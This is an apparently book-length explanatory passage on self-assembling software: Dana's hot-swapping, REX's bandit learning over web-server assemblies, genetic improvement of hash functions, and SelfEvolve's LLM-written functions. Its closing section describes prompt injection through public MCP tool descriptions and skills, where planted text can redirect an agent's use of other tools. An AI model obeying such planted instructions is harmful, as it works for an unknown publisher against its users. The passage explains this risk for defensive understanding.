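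Several of Dana's rules work well for replacing parts while a program runs. Objects have no data that other objects can change directly, so every change of state goes through a function call, which Dana can hold. Another rule limits which objects may create lasting references. Suppose that object *a* receives a reference to object *b*, creates a third object *c*, and has *b* keep a reference to *c*. If the replacement for *a* would never have connected *b* and *c*, *b* is left with a link that could not exist in the new assembly. Dana prevents this by allowing an object to store references only in objects that it created. Those objects and their links disappear along with their creator. References that a function uses only until it returns are exempt.

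This rule would also forbid some common designs, such as a window that registers with a button to be notified of every click. Dana therefore provides events, which a button sends to all its listeners without identifying them. When an object is removed, Dana deletes its registrations, leaving no trace that other objects can detect.

The argument is less convincing when one object changes another. Porter and Rodrigues Filho take a program that opens a file and passes it to a parser, a component that turns text into structured data. The parser moves the reading position in the file, so a swap can leave that position somewhere the new parser would not have put it. They reply that the programmer did not know which parser would receive the file, and so must write code that works wherever the parser leaves the position. That is a reasonable rule, but the compiler does not check that programmers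 follow it. Code that wrongly relies on the position being at the end of the file could pass the tests with every available parser, if they all finish there, and fail only when a swap interrupts the parsing.

The guarantee also depends on hand-written code to convert transfer fields correctly. If a hash map leaves out an entry when it copies its contents into the list, the protocol will deliver the incomplete list unchanged.

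Porter and Rodrigues Filho acknowledge one gap in the rules. A function may return data in a form specific to one variant, and the rest of the program may keep that data after the variant has been replaced. The calendar's "25/04" and the security token are both examples, so Dana as described in 2021 would not prevent either failure. Porter and Rodrigues Filho suggest that programmers could mark such data, and that Dana could then delay a swap until no other part of the program holds any of it. This would bring back the waiting that Dana's short pauses were meant to avoid, and a program that never released a marked item would block the swap permanently. They say that variant-specific data is rare in their experience, because interfaces tend to define what they return in neutral terms, but they give no count.

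The evidence for the overall claim is a proof sketch and eight years of building systems in Dana, from databases to graphical interfaces. The sketch assumes that every assembly has passed the same tests. If assembly B is untested, a guarantee that the program lands in one of B's own states provides little assurance. REX assumes that testing has been done, and the number of possible switches between assemblies grows even faster than the number of assemblies.

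Even a correct swap can affect what the controller learns. Suppose the controller replaces a cache that discards the least recently used page with one that discards the least frequently used. The old cache can pass on its stored pages, but it never counted how often clients requested each one, so the new cache has to start counting from zero. It may discard popular pages at first, and the response times the controller receives in those seconds will make the new cache look worse than it is.

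## How the system learns which assembly works best

When the controller of a self-assembling system first receives its list of assemblies, it has no standard for a good result. An average response time of 2 milliseconds from the web server may be the best available or far from it. To find out, the controller has to try other assemblies on live requests. Some of these will be slower, so some visitors will wait longer for a response.

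### A slot machine with 42 arms

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several arms and wants the largest total payout. Each arm pays random amounts around its own unknown average. Always pulling the arm that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but any other arm may pay less. In the web server, each of the 42 assemblies is an arm. The controller selects one, runs it for 10 seconds and receives a reward. Porter and colleagues define the reward as 1 divided by the average response time in milliseconds, so an average of 2 milliseconds gives a reward of 0.5 and an average of half a millisecond gives a reward of 2.

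The simplest strategy is to try every assembly once and keep the best. Porter and Rodrigues Filho used this exhaustive method in their first experiments, where trying 42 assemblies for 10 seconds each took 420 seconds. The controller then kept monitoring the chosen assembly. If the requests looked different or performance stayed poor for three windows in a row, it either switched back to an assembly that had performed best under similar conditions or started another round of trials.

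In one test, clients requested small text files for 700 seconds, images for 1,200 seconds, and then text again. The controller ran a full round of trials in each of the first two phases, and particularly poor assemblies caused two spikes in response time. When the text requests returned, the controller reused the assembly it had previously chosen for text, without new trials. Over the whole test, the server spent more time at its best performance than it did with either of two fixed assemblies, one suited to the text and the other to the images. However, trials took up 60 per cent of the first phase, and every component added to the pool would make the rounds longer.

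### Thompson sampling

REX uses a less wasteful method called Thompson sampling, which selects each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The controller keeps a bell curve for each arm, centred on the arm's estimated average reward. The curve is wider when the estimate is less certain, as it is for an arm with few trials. Before each window, the controller draws one random number from each curve and selects the arm with the highest number.

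Suppose assembly A has averaged 1.0 over ten trials, and assembly B earned 0.8 in its only trial. A's curve is narrow, so its draws stay close to 1.0. B's curve is wide, so a draw of 1.2 is quite possible and would give B another trial. If B does badly again, its curve narrows around a low value and B will rarely win a draw. The controller therefore spends most of its trials on assemblies that have done well or have had few trials, though it still occasionally tries ones that are probably slow.

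### Eleven coefficients for 42 assemblies

Thompson sampling by itself would still have to learn about 42 arms separately. But many assemblies share components, and a trial of one caching server should provide some information about the others. Porter and colleagues therefore adapted a method by the statistician Steven Scott and estimate the effects of components instead of whole assemblies. They model the expected reward of an assembly as a sum:

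expected reward = base + request handler + HTTP handler + compressor + cache

The base is the reward of the plain server that starts a new thread for each client. Each of the other terms is the difference a component makes compared with the default component for its interface, whose own term is zero. The model needs these coefficients:

- 1 for the base
- 1 for using a thread pool
- 3 for the HTTP handlers that compress, cache, or do both
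- 1 for the second compressor
- 5 for the caches other than the default one

That makes 11 unknown numbers instead of 42. A seventh cache would raise the number of assemblies to 48 but the number of coefficients only to 12.

The controller stores the assemblies as a table of 42 rows and 11 columns, with a 1 wherever an assembly uses the component in question and a 0 elsewhere. Each cycle then has five steps:

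1. From all the results so far, the controller calculates a probability distribution over the 11 coefficients.
2. It draws one random set of coefficients from that distribution.
3. It multiplies the table by this set, which gives a predicted reward for all 42 assemblies at once.
4. It switches to the assembly with the highest prediction.
5. It waits 10 seconds, calculates the reward and adds the result to its records.

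Step 1 is a Bayesian linear regression, which combines a starting guess with the evidence. Let X be the list of table rows for the assemblies tried so far, y the rewards they earned, and β₀ the starting guess. The best estimate of the coefficients is then

β = (XᵀX + Λ₀)⁻¹ (Λ₀β₀ + Xᵀy)

where Λ₀ sets the weight of the starting guess. Porter and colleagues gave it a low weight of 0.1 for each coefficient. They set the base to 1 and everything else to 0, since the controller has no reason at first to think that any component helps or harms. The draw in step 2 comes from a bell-shaped distribution around β, which is widest for the components with the least evidence.

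For example, suppose the first assembly tried has a thread pool, the caching handler and a cache that discards the least recently used page. The starting guess predicts a reward of 1, but the server takes 2 milliseconds and earns only 0.5. The regression cannot yet tell which part is responsible, so it lowers all four coefficients involved (the base, the thread pool, the handler and the cache) by about 0.12 each. Its estimates for some of the assemblies are now:

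| Assembly | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| The one just tried | 0.51 |
| The same, but with a new thread per client | 0.63 |
| Plain server with a thread pool | 0.76 |
| Plain server with a new thread per client | 0.88 |

Each trial changes the system's estimate for every assembly, especially those similar to the one tried. If an assembly performs badly, later trials that reuse some of its parts will show which parts were responsible.

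### Which assembly wins under which conditions

This kind of learning is useful only if the best assembly changes with the traffic. Porter and colleagues checked whether it does by running every assembly against 12 patterns of requests. The table gives the time, in milliseconds, of the fastest assembly of each type for six of the patterns. Servers that only compressed were consistently the slowest.

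| Requests | File size | Plain | Cache | Cache and compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text file, repeated | 4 kB | 1.18 | **0.59** | 0.63 |
| One text file, repeated | 157 kB | 11.94 | 9.56 | **0.70** |
| One image, repeated | 85 kB | 4.02 | **0.66** | 0.74 |
| 20 text files in turn | 4 kB | **1.25** | 2.93 | 2.52 |
| 20 text files in turn | 157 kB | 19.27 | 19.66 | **3.04** |
| 20 images in turn | 1.7 MB | **156.50** | 156.64 | 157.66 |

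No type is best for every workload. A server with a cache and no compression is best when every client requests the same small text file, but it takes more than twice as long as the plain server when clients cycle through 20 such files. The times had a standard deviation of around 0.2 milliseconds, so the first two results in the last row are effectively tied.

Some of these results depend on details that few engineers would predict. The caches did badly with 20 files partly because their hash tables put several files in the same slot and then had to search through them one by one. An engineer who saw this might fix the hash function, but the controller can only avoid the caches, so the flaw may go unnoticed.

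Hardware also affects how the assemblies compare. Rodrigues Filho and Porter repeated their tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. With small text files, a server with caching and compression clearly differed in speed from the plain server on the data-centre machine, but the two were almost equal on the Pi. The results of the two 2016 studies also conflict for repeated image requests. In the REX measurements, caching alone was faster than caching with compression at all three image sizes, while Rodrigues Filho and Porter found the opposite. These differences are a reason to measure on the machine that will do the work and to avoid treating either set of results as a general rule about web servers.

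### What a sum of effects can miss

The regression assumes that each component adds or subtracts the same amount whatever it is combined with. This assumption can fail badly, as it does for the 157-kilobyte text file. Caching alone reduces the plain server's response time from 11.94 to 9.56 milliseconds, and compression alone increases it. If the controller had tried the two only separately, a model with one coefficient for each would predict that a server with both is slower than one with caching alone. The measured time with both is 0.70 milliseconds, about 14 times faster than with caching alone.

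The gain comes from combining the two features. The server compresses the file once, from 157 to about 13 kilobytes, and answers every later request with the compressed copy from memory. Without caching, it would have to compress the file again for each request, and caching alone would still mean sending the full file each time.

REX finds this combination because a programmer wrote it as one component. The HTTP handler that does both has its own coefficient, so the model does not have to estimate its performance from the other two. Combinations that nobody wrote as a single component have no coefficient of their own. Each cache, for example, has one coefficient whether the pages it stores are compressed or not. If a cache worked well only with compressed pages, the model would average its good and bad results. Giving the caches separate coefficients under each handler would solve this and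 add only five unknowns, but someone would have to suspect the problem first. A model that allowed for every possible combination would need 42 coefficients and would lose the advantage of sharing them between assemblies.

### How quickly REX learns

Porter and colleagues ran each learning test 1,000 times. They measured regret, the difference between the reward the controller earned and the reward of the best assembly, which they knew from the manual tests.

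| Requests | Time until choices were good |
|---|---|
| Small text files | about 50 seconds |
| Large text files | about 200 seconds |
| Log of traffic to a NASA web server | about 400 seconds |
| Trying each assembly once | 420 seconds |

The first result is impressive because five windows were enough, while an exhaustive search needs 42. Regret was still occasionally high afterwards because the controller kept experimenting. The task may also have been easier than choosing among 42 very different assemblies, since 36 of them have a cache, and when clients keep requesting a single file, it should make little difference which page a cache would discard when full.

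Learning took longer with large files because the server completed fewer requests in each window, which gave the controller less information. These were probably not the 157-kilobyte files in the earlier table, since the published regret is far too small to match those times. The NASA log was harder still because it mixes many kinds of request in changing proportions, so two assemblies rarely face the same traffic. Regret fell steadily over the first 40 windows, barely fewer than it would take to try every assembly once. The regression saved the least time in this test, which was the most realistic.

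The large-file test also needed human help. The researchers saw that their starting values did not suit the longer response times, so they divided those values by ten. They note that the system could choose the values itself by first sampling some response times. Even in the original setting, the starting guess of 1 was less optimistic than intended. It was supposed to exceed any real reward so that the system would favor untried assemblies, but every server that answers in less than a millisecond earns more than 1.

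The reward formula causes part of the difficulty. Because it divides 1 by the response time, it magnifies differences between fast servers and shrinks differences between slow ones. An improvement from 0.63 to 0.59 milliseconds raises the reward by 0.108. An improvement from 160.81 to 150.72 milliseconds, which caching achieved for the largest image, raises it by only 0.0004. The formula therefore gives a saving of 0.04 milliseconds about 260 times the weight of a saving of 10 milliseconds. Minimising response time directly would rank two assemblies in the same order, but the choice of formula affects how easily the controller can tell a real difference from noise.

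### Remembering earlier conditions

In a standard bandit problem, each arm's average reward never changes. When web traffic changes, old results become misleading, and the controller has to unlearn them before it can find the new best assembly. If the old traffic returns, the controller has to start again.

Porter and colleagues dealt with this by sorting windows into four kinds of traffic, based on whether each of two features is high or low. One feature, which they call entropy, is meant to capture how many different files clients request. The other is the share of text. They then gave the HTTP handlers separate coefficients for the conditions they expected to matter: text for compression, entropy for caching, and both for the handler that compresses and caches. This raised the number of coefficients from 11 to 18. When making each choice, the controller treats the next window as the same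 kind as the last.

To test this memory, they alternated two patterns of requests every ten windows. Without categories, the controller did not clearly improve, because each change undid what it had just learned. With categories, it learned during the first few phases and then consistently chose well, except for a short lapse after each change while it waited for a window of new data.

People who knew how web servers work defined the categories, using rough rules. The classifier classified entropy as low if more than half of the requests were for one type of file, such as text. A thousand requests for a thousand different text files would therefore count as low entropy, even though a cache would help little with them. The rules also make one of the four categories impossible. If more than half of the requests are for text, the share of text is high and entropy is low, so traffic can never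 be high in both.

Rodrigues Filho and Porter tried to avoid hand-made categories. During a round of trials, their exhaustive controller recorded the lowest and highest value of each type of event, such as the volume of text requested, and used these ranges to describe the traffic. This distinguished requests for text from requests for images, but it could not distinguish repeated requests for one text file from requests for many, because no event recorded how much the files varied.

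In one test, the controller settled on a caching server for repeated requests. The researchers then switched to varied requests, and the server slowed down. After a new round of trials, the controller correctly chose a server without a cache, and response times fell to about their earlier level. The controller took this drop as a sign that the repeated requests were back and restored the cache, which slowed responses again. It kept alternating between the two servers until the researchers changed the traffic. Each decision followed from the data the controller had, but that data didn't show whether the requests were repeated or varied.

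### The cost of experimenting on a live system

A trial of a bad assembly affects whoever is using the server at the time. With the 157-kilobyte text file, only the 24 assemblies that both cache and compress can benefit from stored compressed pages. An exhaustive search therefore spends the other 18 windows, or three of its seven minutes, on servers that take at least 13 times as long as the best one. Thompson sampling reduces the time spent on bad assemblies but cannot eliminate it, because the controller has to try some of them to learn which to avoid. Porter and Rodrigues Filho suggest giving an assembly less time the worse it appears to be.

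The system could also learn offline, on a copy that replays recorded requests while the live server keeps its best known assembly. This would protect users from trials of bad assemblies. But the copy needs its own machines, and it may not identify the assembly that works best on the live server, because that may depend on memory and processor load that are hard to reproduce.

The length of the window affects the cost as well. Rodrigues Filho and Porter ran the exhaustive controller on the same part of the NASA log with five different windows. Their counts of switches show how many full rounds of 42 trials it made, and from this follows the time it spent on them:

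| Window | Rounds of trials | Time spent on them | Other switches | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 | 5 min | 186 | 1 hour |
| 2 s | 6 | 8 min | 124 | 1 hour |
| 5 s | 3 | 10.5 min | 15 | 50 min |
| 10 s | 2 | 14 min | 20 | 39 min |
| 20 s | 2 | 28 min | 0 | 48 min |

With short windows, the controller reacted to random variation and kept switching assemblies. With 20-second windows, it spent more than half of the test on trials, and its description of the traffic was so broad that it never switched afterwards. Ten-second windows worked best in this test, but Rodrigues Filho and Porter expect the ideal length to differ between applications, workloads and machines. The window length is another setting that people have to choose before they know the conditions.

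### When the measurements mislead

Traffic may change in the middle of a round, so that one assembly gets easy requests and the next gets hard ones. The controller may then rate the first assembly higher because its requests were easier. When Rodrigues Filho and Porter switched repeatedly between two workloads during a round of trials, the controller ended up with an assembly slightly worse than the best. They considered this less serious than the endless alternation, but a single test is only weak evidence for that.

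An assembly can also change the conditions under which the controller evaluates it. Suppose clients send a new request as soon as they receive a reply. A faster server then completes more requests in 10 seconds, so the controller records heavier traffic than it would with a slower server. The controller may treat the two assemblies as having faced different conditions, although the clients behaved the same way throughout. Researchers call this a self-referential fitness landscape, meaning that the scores of the options depend partly on which option is running.

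Recording a range of values for each round was meant to cover the traffic measured under both fast and slow assemblies. But a range wide enough to hide the effects of the assembly may also hide real changes in the traffic. The controller should respond only to the real changes, and a count of requests does not distinguish them from the assembly's effects.

Porter and colleagues measured response time at the server, from the arrival of a request to the sending of the last byte. This leaves out some of the delay a visitor experiences, such as the time a browser needs to unpack a compressed page. The average for a window can also look good while a few visitors wait a long time. The measurements also leave out energy use, although Lancaster University presented lower energy consumption in data centres as a likely benefit of REX. A faster server may well use less power, but a controller that receives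 only response times cannot identify which of two equally fast assemblies uses less.

The controller will sacrifice anything the reward leaves out if doing so increases speed. This can happen even when the learning method works correctly, and better learning can make it worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find an assembly that scores well by sacrificing something unmeasured. One example would be the cache described earlier, which returns wrong pages quickly.

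### Larger systems and later methods

The number of assemblies grows fastest when several machines work together. *Emergent Software Systems* (Rodrigues Filho, Porter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two web servers with 50 assemblies each. A load balancer, a program that divides requests between them, has 10 assemblies of its own. The whole system has 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 assemblies, and a third server raises this to 1,250,000. At 10 seconds per trial, trying each assembly once would take about three days with two servers and 145 days with three, and the traffic would change many times before the search was over.

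One response is to give the learning method more information about how the options are related. In *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019) argued that existing methods were slow because they explored at random, and that they failed to detect changes in the set of options. They proposed guiding the search with a feature model, a structured description of a system's options. REX's regression also uses structure, but derives it from the components' interfaces, so nobody has to write a separate model. This approach works as long as components with the same interface are the right units to compare.

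The Emergent Web Server, which Rodrigues Filho and colleagues released as a shared test case in 2022, lets an outside learning program list the assemblies, switch between them, and add or remove components. The group named four open problems: choosing and tuning a learning algorithm, coping with the number of combinations, learning while conditions change, and updating what the system has learned when components are added or removed. REX had addressed the second and third problems six years earlier, so listing them as open suggests that its solutions were far from general.

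*Exploring Multi-armed Bandits Learning Strategies in the Emergent Web Server* (Rockembach, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) returned to simpler methods, comparing two algorithms that treat the 42 assemblies as unrelated. Both begin by trying each assembly once. After that, epsilon-greedy picks a random assembly in one trial out of ten and the best one so far in the other nine. The share of random picks never falls, and some may go to assemblies that have already performed terribly. The other algorithm, UCB1, adds a bonus to each assembly's average reward and picks the assembly with the highest total. In its standard form, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of trials and n is the number with that assembly. The bonus is large for assemblies with few trials and shrinks as they are tried more.

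Rockembach and colleagues report that UCB1 can identify the best assembly without prior knowledge of web servers. This supports the claim that such learning works, but not the claim that it can be fast, because a method that starts by trying all 42 assemblies cannot beat exhaustive search in its first round. Their program improves on the earlier experiments by waiting for a warm-up period after each switch before it starts measuring, which reduces the disadvantage of a new cache that has not yet filled. Users still get slow responses during the warm-up, but the controller no longer counts them.

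Their program also collects processor use, memory use and throughput, but uses only response time as the reward. Adding more measurements to the reward requires deciding how much weight to give each. SWIM, another test system for adaptive software, combines response time, advertising revenue and the cost of running servers into one number. These goals conflict, since showing more advertisements brings in money but slows the pages down. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies a method designed for several objectives to the Emergent Web Server. Even with such a method, someone has to decide how many milliseconds a visitor should wait to save a given amount of energy.

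## How new parts enter the pool

A controller can only choose among the components in its pool. In the web server, it could avoid the caches whose hash tables worked badly, but a programmer would have had to write a better hash table.

A program can now also breed new components from old ones, a language model can write them on request, and an AI agent can fetch them from a public source. Safety depends mainly on which checks the code undergoes before it starts handling real work.

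### Breeding components from recorded calls

Genetic improvement changes existing source code by random variation and selection, in imitation of biological evolution. Researchers mostly use it to repair bugs in large programs. McGowan, Wild and Porter (2018), in *Experiments in Genetic Divergence for Emergent Systems*, used it to produce new variants of a component in the Lancaster web server. Faulkner Rainford and Porter, in *Code and Data Synthesis for Genetic Improvement in Emergent Software Systems*, later rebuilt and extended the method. The full process has six steps:

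1. Once the controller has settled on an assembly, the system picks one component and records the calls that other components make to it through its interface.
2. It sends the recording and the component's source code to a separate program, the improver.
3. The improver makes a set of identical copies and changes most of them at random, by inserting, deleting or altering a line.
4. It replays the recorded calls on every copy and gives each one a score, mainly for performance.
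5. Copies with better scores have a better chance of a place in the next generation, and the best two always survive unchanged. The improver also copies lines from one survivor into another, which researchers call crossover.
6. After many rounds of steps 3 to 5, the improver adds the best copy to the pool, and the controller can try it on live traffic.

The recording has to be short because making it disturbs the running system. The component is short too, usually 100 to 200 lines, so it contains little code to reuse. By contrast, an improver that repairs bugs in a large program can reuse lines from elsewhere in that program. Faulkner Rainford and Porter cite a finding that, in large bodies of Java code, existing code could have supplied 43 per cent of the changes programmers made. To make up for the shortage in small components, the Lancaster improvers also generate new code. They might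 declare a new variable, combine two existing ones or insert an empty loop for later mutations to fill. The mutations follow the language's grammar, so nearly all the results compile.

Both sets of experiments tested only the improver. The researchers assumed that the recordings already existed, and they evaluated the winning code offline.

### Results on hash tables

The best-documented experiments concern hash tables. A hash table stores values under keys, such as web pages under their file names, and divides these entries among a fixed number of buckets. A hash function turns each key into a bucket number, so the program searches only one bucket to find a value. The search is fastest when the keys are spread evenly among the buckets.

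McGowan and colleagues started with the 92-line hash table that the web server's caches use. They prepared three recordings and ran the improver for six hours per experiment, scoring each copy partly on how close it came to a perfectly even spread. The best variant for the first recording reached 98 per cent on that recording, and 93 and 92 per cent on the other two. The best variant for the second also reached 98 per cent on its own recording, but only 84 and 67 per cent on the others. The best variant for the third did fairly well on all three recordings. Emergent software needs differences like these, because a controller can't improve performance by switching between variants that perform alike. Some runs of the improver produced no improvement.

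The improver also found a solution the researchers had not expected. Its mutations could change constants, and in some runs they changed the number of buckets. This is a legitimate way to spread keys more evenly, but a larger table takes more memory, which the score did not include.

Faulkner Rainford and Porter confined the changes to the hash function. Their starting function multiplies the key's character codes, divides the product by the number of buckets, which is 100, and takes the remainder. For "cab" the product is 99 × 97 × 98 = 941,094, so the word goes into bucket 94. The function is weak because the letter d has the code 100, which puts "bad", "dad" and most other words containing a d into bucket 0. Gains over this function are a poor guide to what the method would achieve with a well-designed one.

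If kᵢ is the code of the character at position i, starting from 0, the change in one of the best functions after 200 generations was:

original: ∏ kᵢ

evolved: 2 k₀² ∏ kᵢ²

The new function multiplies by every character twice, which spreads the results over a much larger range before taking the remainder. Most of the benefit came from one line that crossover had duplicated. A later mutation could easily delete that line, and when the experiment rewarded only speed, the population's average quality fell markedly after about 100 generations. In that version, the best function in each generation improved by about 10 per cent on average, mostly within the first 50 generations. The gains were smaller on words that the improver had not used.

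A second study, by Faulkner Rainford and Porter, looked more closely at this gap. They took words from *The Economist*, *The Sun*, the French newspaper *Le Monde* and two Polish newspapers, and trained hash functions on each group. Functions trained on *The Economist* improved by up to 40 per cent on unseen words from the same source, measured by a score that combined running time and code length. On Polish words, functions trained on Polish did better than the original function, while those trained on the other sources did worse.

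Later work tries to make the search more efficient. In *Using Phylogenetic Analysis to Enhance Genetic Improvement*, Faulkner Rainford and Porter (2022) traced the ancestry of programs over 600 runs to find which kinds of change had helped. Adjusting the mutations accordingly during a run produced hash functions that scored over 20 per cent better than those from the ordinary method.

The time a search takes also limits its use. A server's traffic may change within minutes, so a six-hour search may produce a specialised component after the conditions it suits have passed, making it useful only if they return. Nemeth, Faulkner Rainford and Porter (2025), in *Reaching Meaningful Diversity with Speciation-Novelty in Genetic Improvement for Software*, propose breeding a varied set of hash tables once and using the closest one as a starting point when conditions change. They report that they could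 control the variety closely and that it can provide useful starting points.

More variants also give the controller more to learn. A second hash table that all six caches in the web server could use would raise the number of assemblies from 42 to 78. In *Open Challenges in Genetic Improvement for Emergent Software Systems*, Faulkner Rainford and Porter leave open whether a system does better with many specialized variants or with a few that each suit a broad class of conditions.

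### Why sorting is harder

Hash functions suit this method because random changes rarely break them. A hash table uses the same function to store a value and to find it again, so it returns the right value as long as the function always gives the same bucket for the same key. Even a function that sends every key to bucket 1 makes the table slow but still correct. Random changes therefore produce many working programs of different quality, and the improver can move gradually from worse ones to better ones.

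A cache's rule for discarding pages has the same property, since if it discards the wrong page, the server only has to read that page from the disk again. Scheduling, which decides the order of waiting tasks, is similar. Németh, Faulkner Rainford and Porter suggest in *Ecosystem Curation in Genetic Improvement for Emergent Software Systems* that their way of grouping hash functions by behaviour might also work for scheduling algorithms.

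A sorting component either returns the list in order or fails. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, works well enough for short lists, but a much longer list might call for shell sort, which first compares items that are far apart. The two programs share little code, and most programs between them do not sort at all, so the improver has nothing to indicate that it is getting closer. Faulkner Rainford and Porter consider moving from one such algorithm to another almost impossible for standard genetic improvement. They discuss making larger random jumps, searching in several places at once and changing the score, but each has drawbacks. They also suggest that people could sketch the outline of a new algorithm and let the improver fill in the details.

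The improvers of 2018 and 2022 could also handle only simple data types, such as numbers and characters, and the 2018 version could not create objects. These limits rule out many ordinary components.

### A recording is an incomplete specification

A recording contains only the calls that clients happened to cause during a short period. It is good evidence of which calls the component has to handle quickly, but it may omit others that the component also has to handle correctly.

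The experiment with *The Sun* shows how an accident in the sample can mislead the improver. Single letters made up 6 per cent of the training words but only 3.1 per cent of the test words. In the real text they were mostly a, i, r, s and t. The letter r was common because one article reported on the R rate, a measure of how fast covid was spreading, while s and t were left over from words such as "don't". The researchers had enlarged the small sample with random strings that had the same word lengths and letter frequencies, but the single letters in these strings came from the whole alphabet. The resulting functions spread all 26 letters well but could crowd the few common ones into the same buckets, so they scored well in training and badly on unseen text. When the researchers swapped the training and test words, the problem disappeared.

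In that case the only harm was lost speed. With a component that is easier to break, the same weakness could produce wrong results. If the recording includes no deletions from a hash table, a mutation that empties the delete function would shorten the code and cause no errors in the replay. A hot swap is also unlikely to occur during the recording. If the code that passes a component's data to its replacement is open to mutation, the improver could damage it, and the fault would appear only when the controller next removed the component.

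Unit tests are supposed to catch such faults, but they are only part of the improver's score. McGowan and colleagues combine the number of tests passed with performance and code length, so a copy that fails a test can stay in the population if it does well otherwise. This may help the search, because a broken program can be a step towards a better one. Faulkner Rainford and Porter add 10 milliseconds to the running time for every wrong answer, to keep fast but incorrect functions from winning. This penalty would rule out a function with many wrong answers. But good functions take about 150 milliseconds on their test of 1,000 words, so a function that takes 130 milliseconds and gets one word wrong would score 140 and beat a correct one that takes 150.

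A stricter design would use the score to guide the search and then require the winner to pass every test before it enters the pool. Neither paper describes such a final check, and REX does not add one.

People can review the improver's output because it is ordinary source code, but evolved code is awkward to read. One of the best functions sets its result to 1 and then squares it three times, which leaves it at 1. It also sets the same variable to zero several times in a row. A reviewer would have to work out which lines matter before judging whether they are correct.

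### Code that a language model writes on request

Genetic improvement looks for better ways to do a job that a component already does. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) describes a system that adds functions the program never had. In an imagined example, someone asks Netflix what people in their city are watching. If the program has no such feature, it writes one, tests it and answers the question without a developer.

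SelfEvolve keeps a library of functions, each with a description of what it does. It handles a request as follows:

1. A dispatcher compares the request with the descriptions. If a function fits, it calls that function. If none does, it turns the request into a name and a short statement of what the new function should do.
2. A generator writes tests from this statement, and then a function to pass them. The function may call others in the library.
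3. The system runs the tests in a separate process. An adjudicator reads the results and either accepts the function or sends it back to step 2 with a list of corrections.
4. After acceptance, another component reads the code and writes more tests, for example for errors and unusual inputs. The system stops any test run that lasts longer than 30 seconds.
5. A second adjudicator accepts the function or sends it back to step 2.
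6. The system saves the accepted function with its description and a note on when to use it, loads it without a restart, and answers the user.

For example, a user might ask for the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The library has no function for this but has one that multiplies matrices, which the new function can call. The same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, performs every role that needs a model, with different instructions for each. In the experiments, the system stopped after six unsuccessful rounds of corrections.

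Fahim and colleagues set 11 tasks and ran each one five times. They compared SelfEvolve with a version that left out the first round of checking (step 3), and with other systems in which several language-model agents write code together:

| Kind of task | SelfEvolve | Without first check | AutoGen | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with existing code (4 tasks) | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
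| Building on an earlier function (3 tasks) | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Processing data (4 tasks) | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 51 of 55 | 40 of 55 | 17 of 55 | 15 of 55 |

A fourth system, AgentCoder, failed every time. The comparison gives SelfEvolve an advantage, because the other systems were designed for developers who give technical instructions and integrate the code themselves, while these tasks started from ordinary users' requests. Removing the first check was a more informative test. With the check, the number of successes rose from 40 to 51 and the average number of rounds fell from 4.7 to 2.2.

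A run counted as a success if the function passed every test the researchers had written by hand. Some of their example checks are loose. One requires the result to contain a field called "titles", and another requires an average rating to lie between 3 and 5, so a wrong average within that range would pass that check. The tests also covered specific inputs and unusual cases, and the researchers read the generated code as a further precaution.

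In real use, nobody would have written these tests in advance. The system would rely on tests from the same model that wrote the function, so the tests and the function could share a mistake. For example, one task was to write an alert for low stock in a shop. If the model took "low" to mean fewer than ten items, when the shop needed a different limit for each product, the function could be wrong and still pass the tests. The second round of tests may not catch the error, because the model writes them after reading the code and may base them on what the code does rather than what it should do. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They gave the roles separate instructions and started each call to the model afresh, and they plan to use different models in future.

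The published results also do not show whether SelfEvolve gave up in each of the four unsuccessful runs or accepted a function that then failed the researchers' tests. A wrong answer is worse than no answer because the user may act on it instead of looking elsewhere. The faulty function also stays in the library, where later requests can use it and new functions can build on it.

The evaluation left out security, speed, behaviour at larger scale and ease of maintenance. It did not test whether a new function would break existing ones, because the researchers kept the tasks independent. Each task needed only one function. Running code in a separate process partly protects against crashes and endless loops, but does not by itself prevent a function from reading private files or sending data elsewhere.

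Fahim and colleagues have consumer software in mind, and say that systems with critical tasks would need guardrails against unwanted changes. They also want users to confirm that a new function does what they meant, but they plan to add the full MAPE-K loop so that SelfEvolve could monitor its functions and start improvements without a request. No user would be waiting for the result of such a change, so nobody would be likely to notice immediately if the system had misunderstood.

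### Tools and skills from public sources

An AI agent that lacks a function can use one that someone else has published instead of writing it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to do this. A program called an MCP server offers tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. When an agent connects, the server lists each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The program that runs the agent adds this list to the text given to the language model. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool for its task, and the program passes the model's call to the server.

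Skills work in a similar way. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. The agent typically receives only the skill's name and a short description at first, and loads the full instructions if the skill seems relevant. Users can install skills from public marketplaces.

REX matches parts by name and type alone, while the choice of an MCP tool depends partly on its description. SelfEvolve's dispatcher also chooses functions by description, but the system generated both the functions and their descriptions, whereas a stranger may have written the description of a public MCP tool.

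The description is therefore part of the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can influence a system. A dishonest publisher can describe a tool so that models choose it more often than they should. The description can also do harm even if the agent never uses the tool. Language models receive instructions and information in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in one tool's description may change how the agent uses another. An attacker can do even more with a skill, because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in it. A scanner that examines only the code of a tool or skill would miss these attacks.

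EnsembleS and the car park platform also depend on honest descriptions. That may be reasonable within one organisation, but not in a marketplace where anyone can publish.

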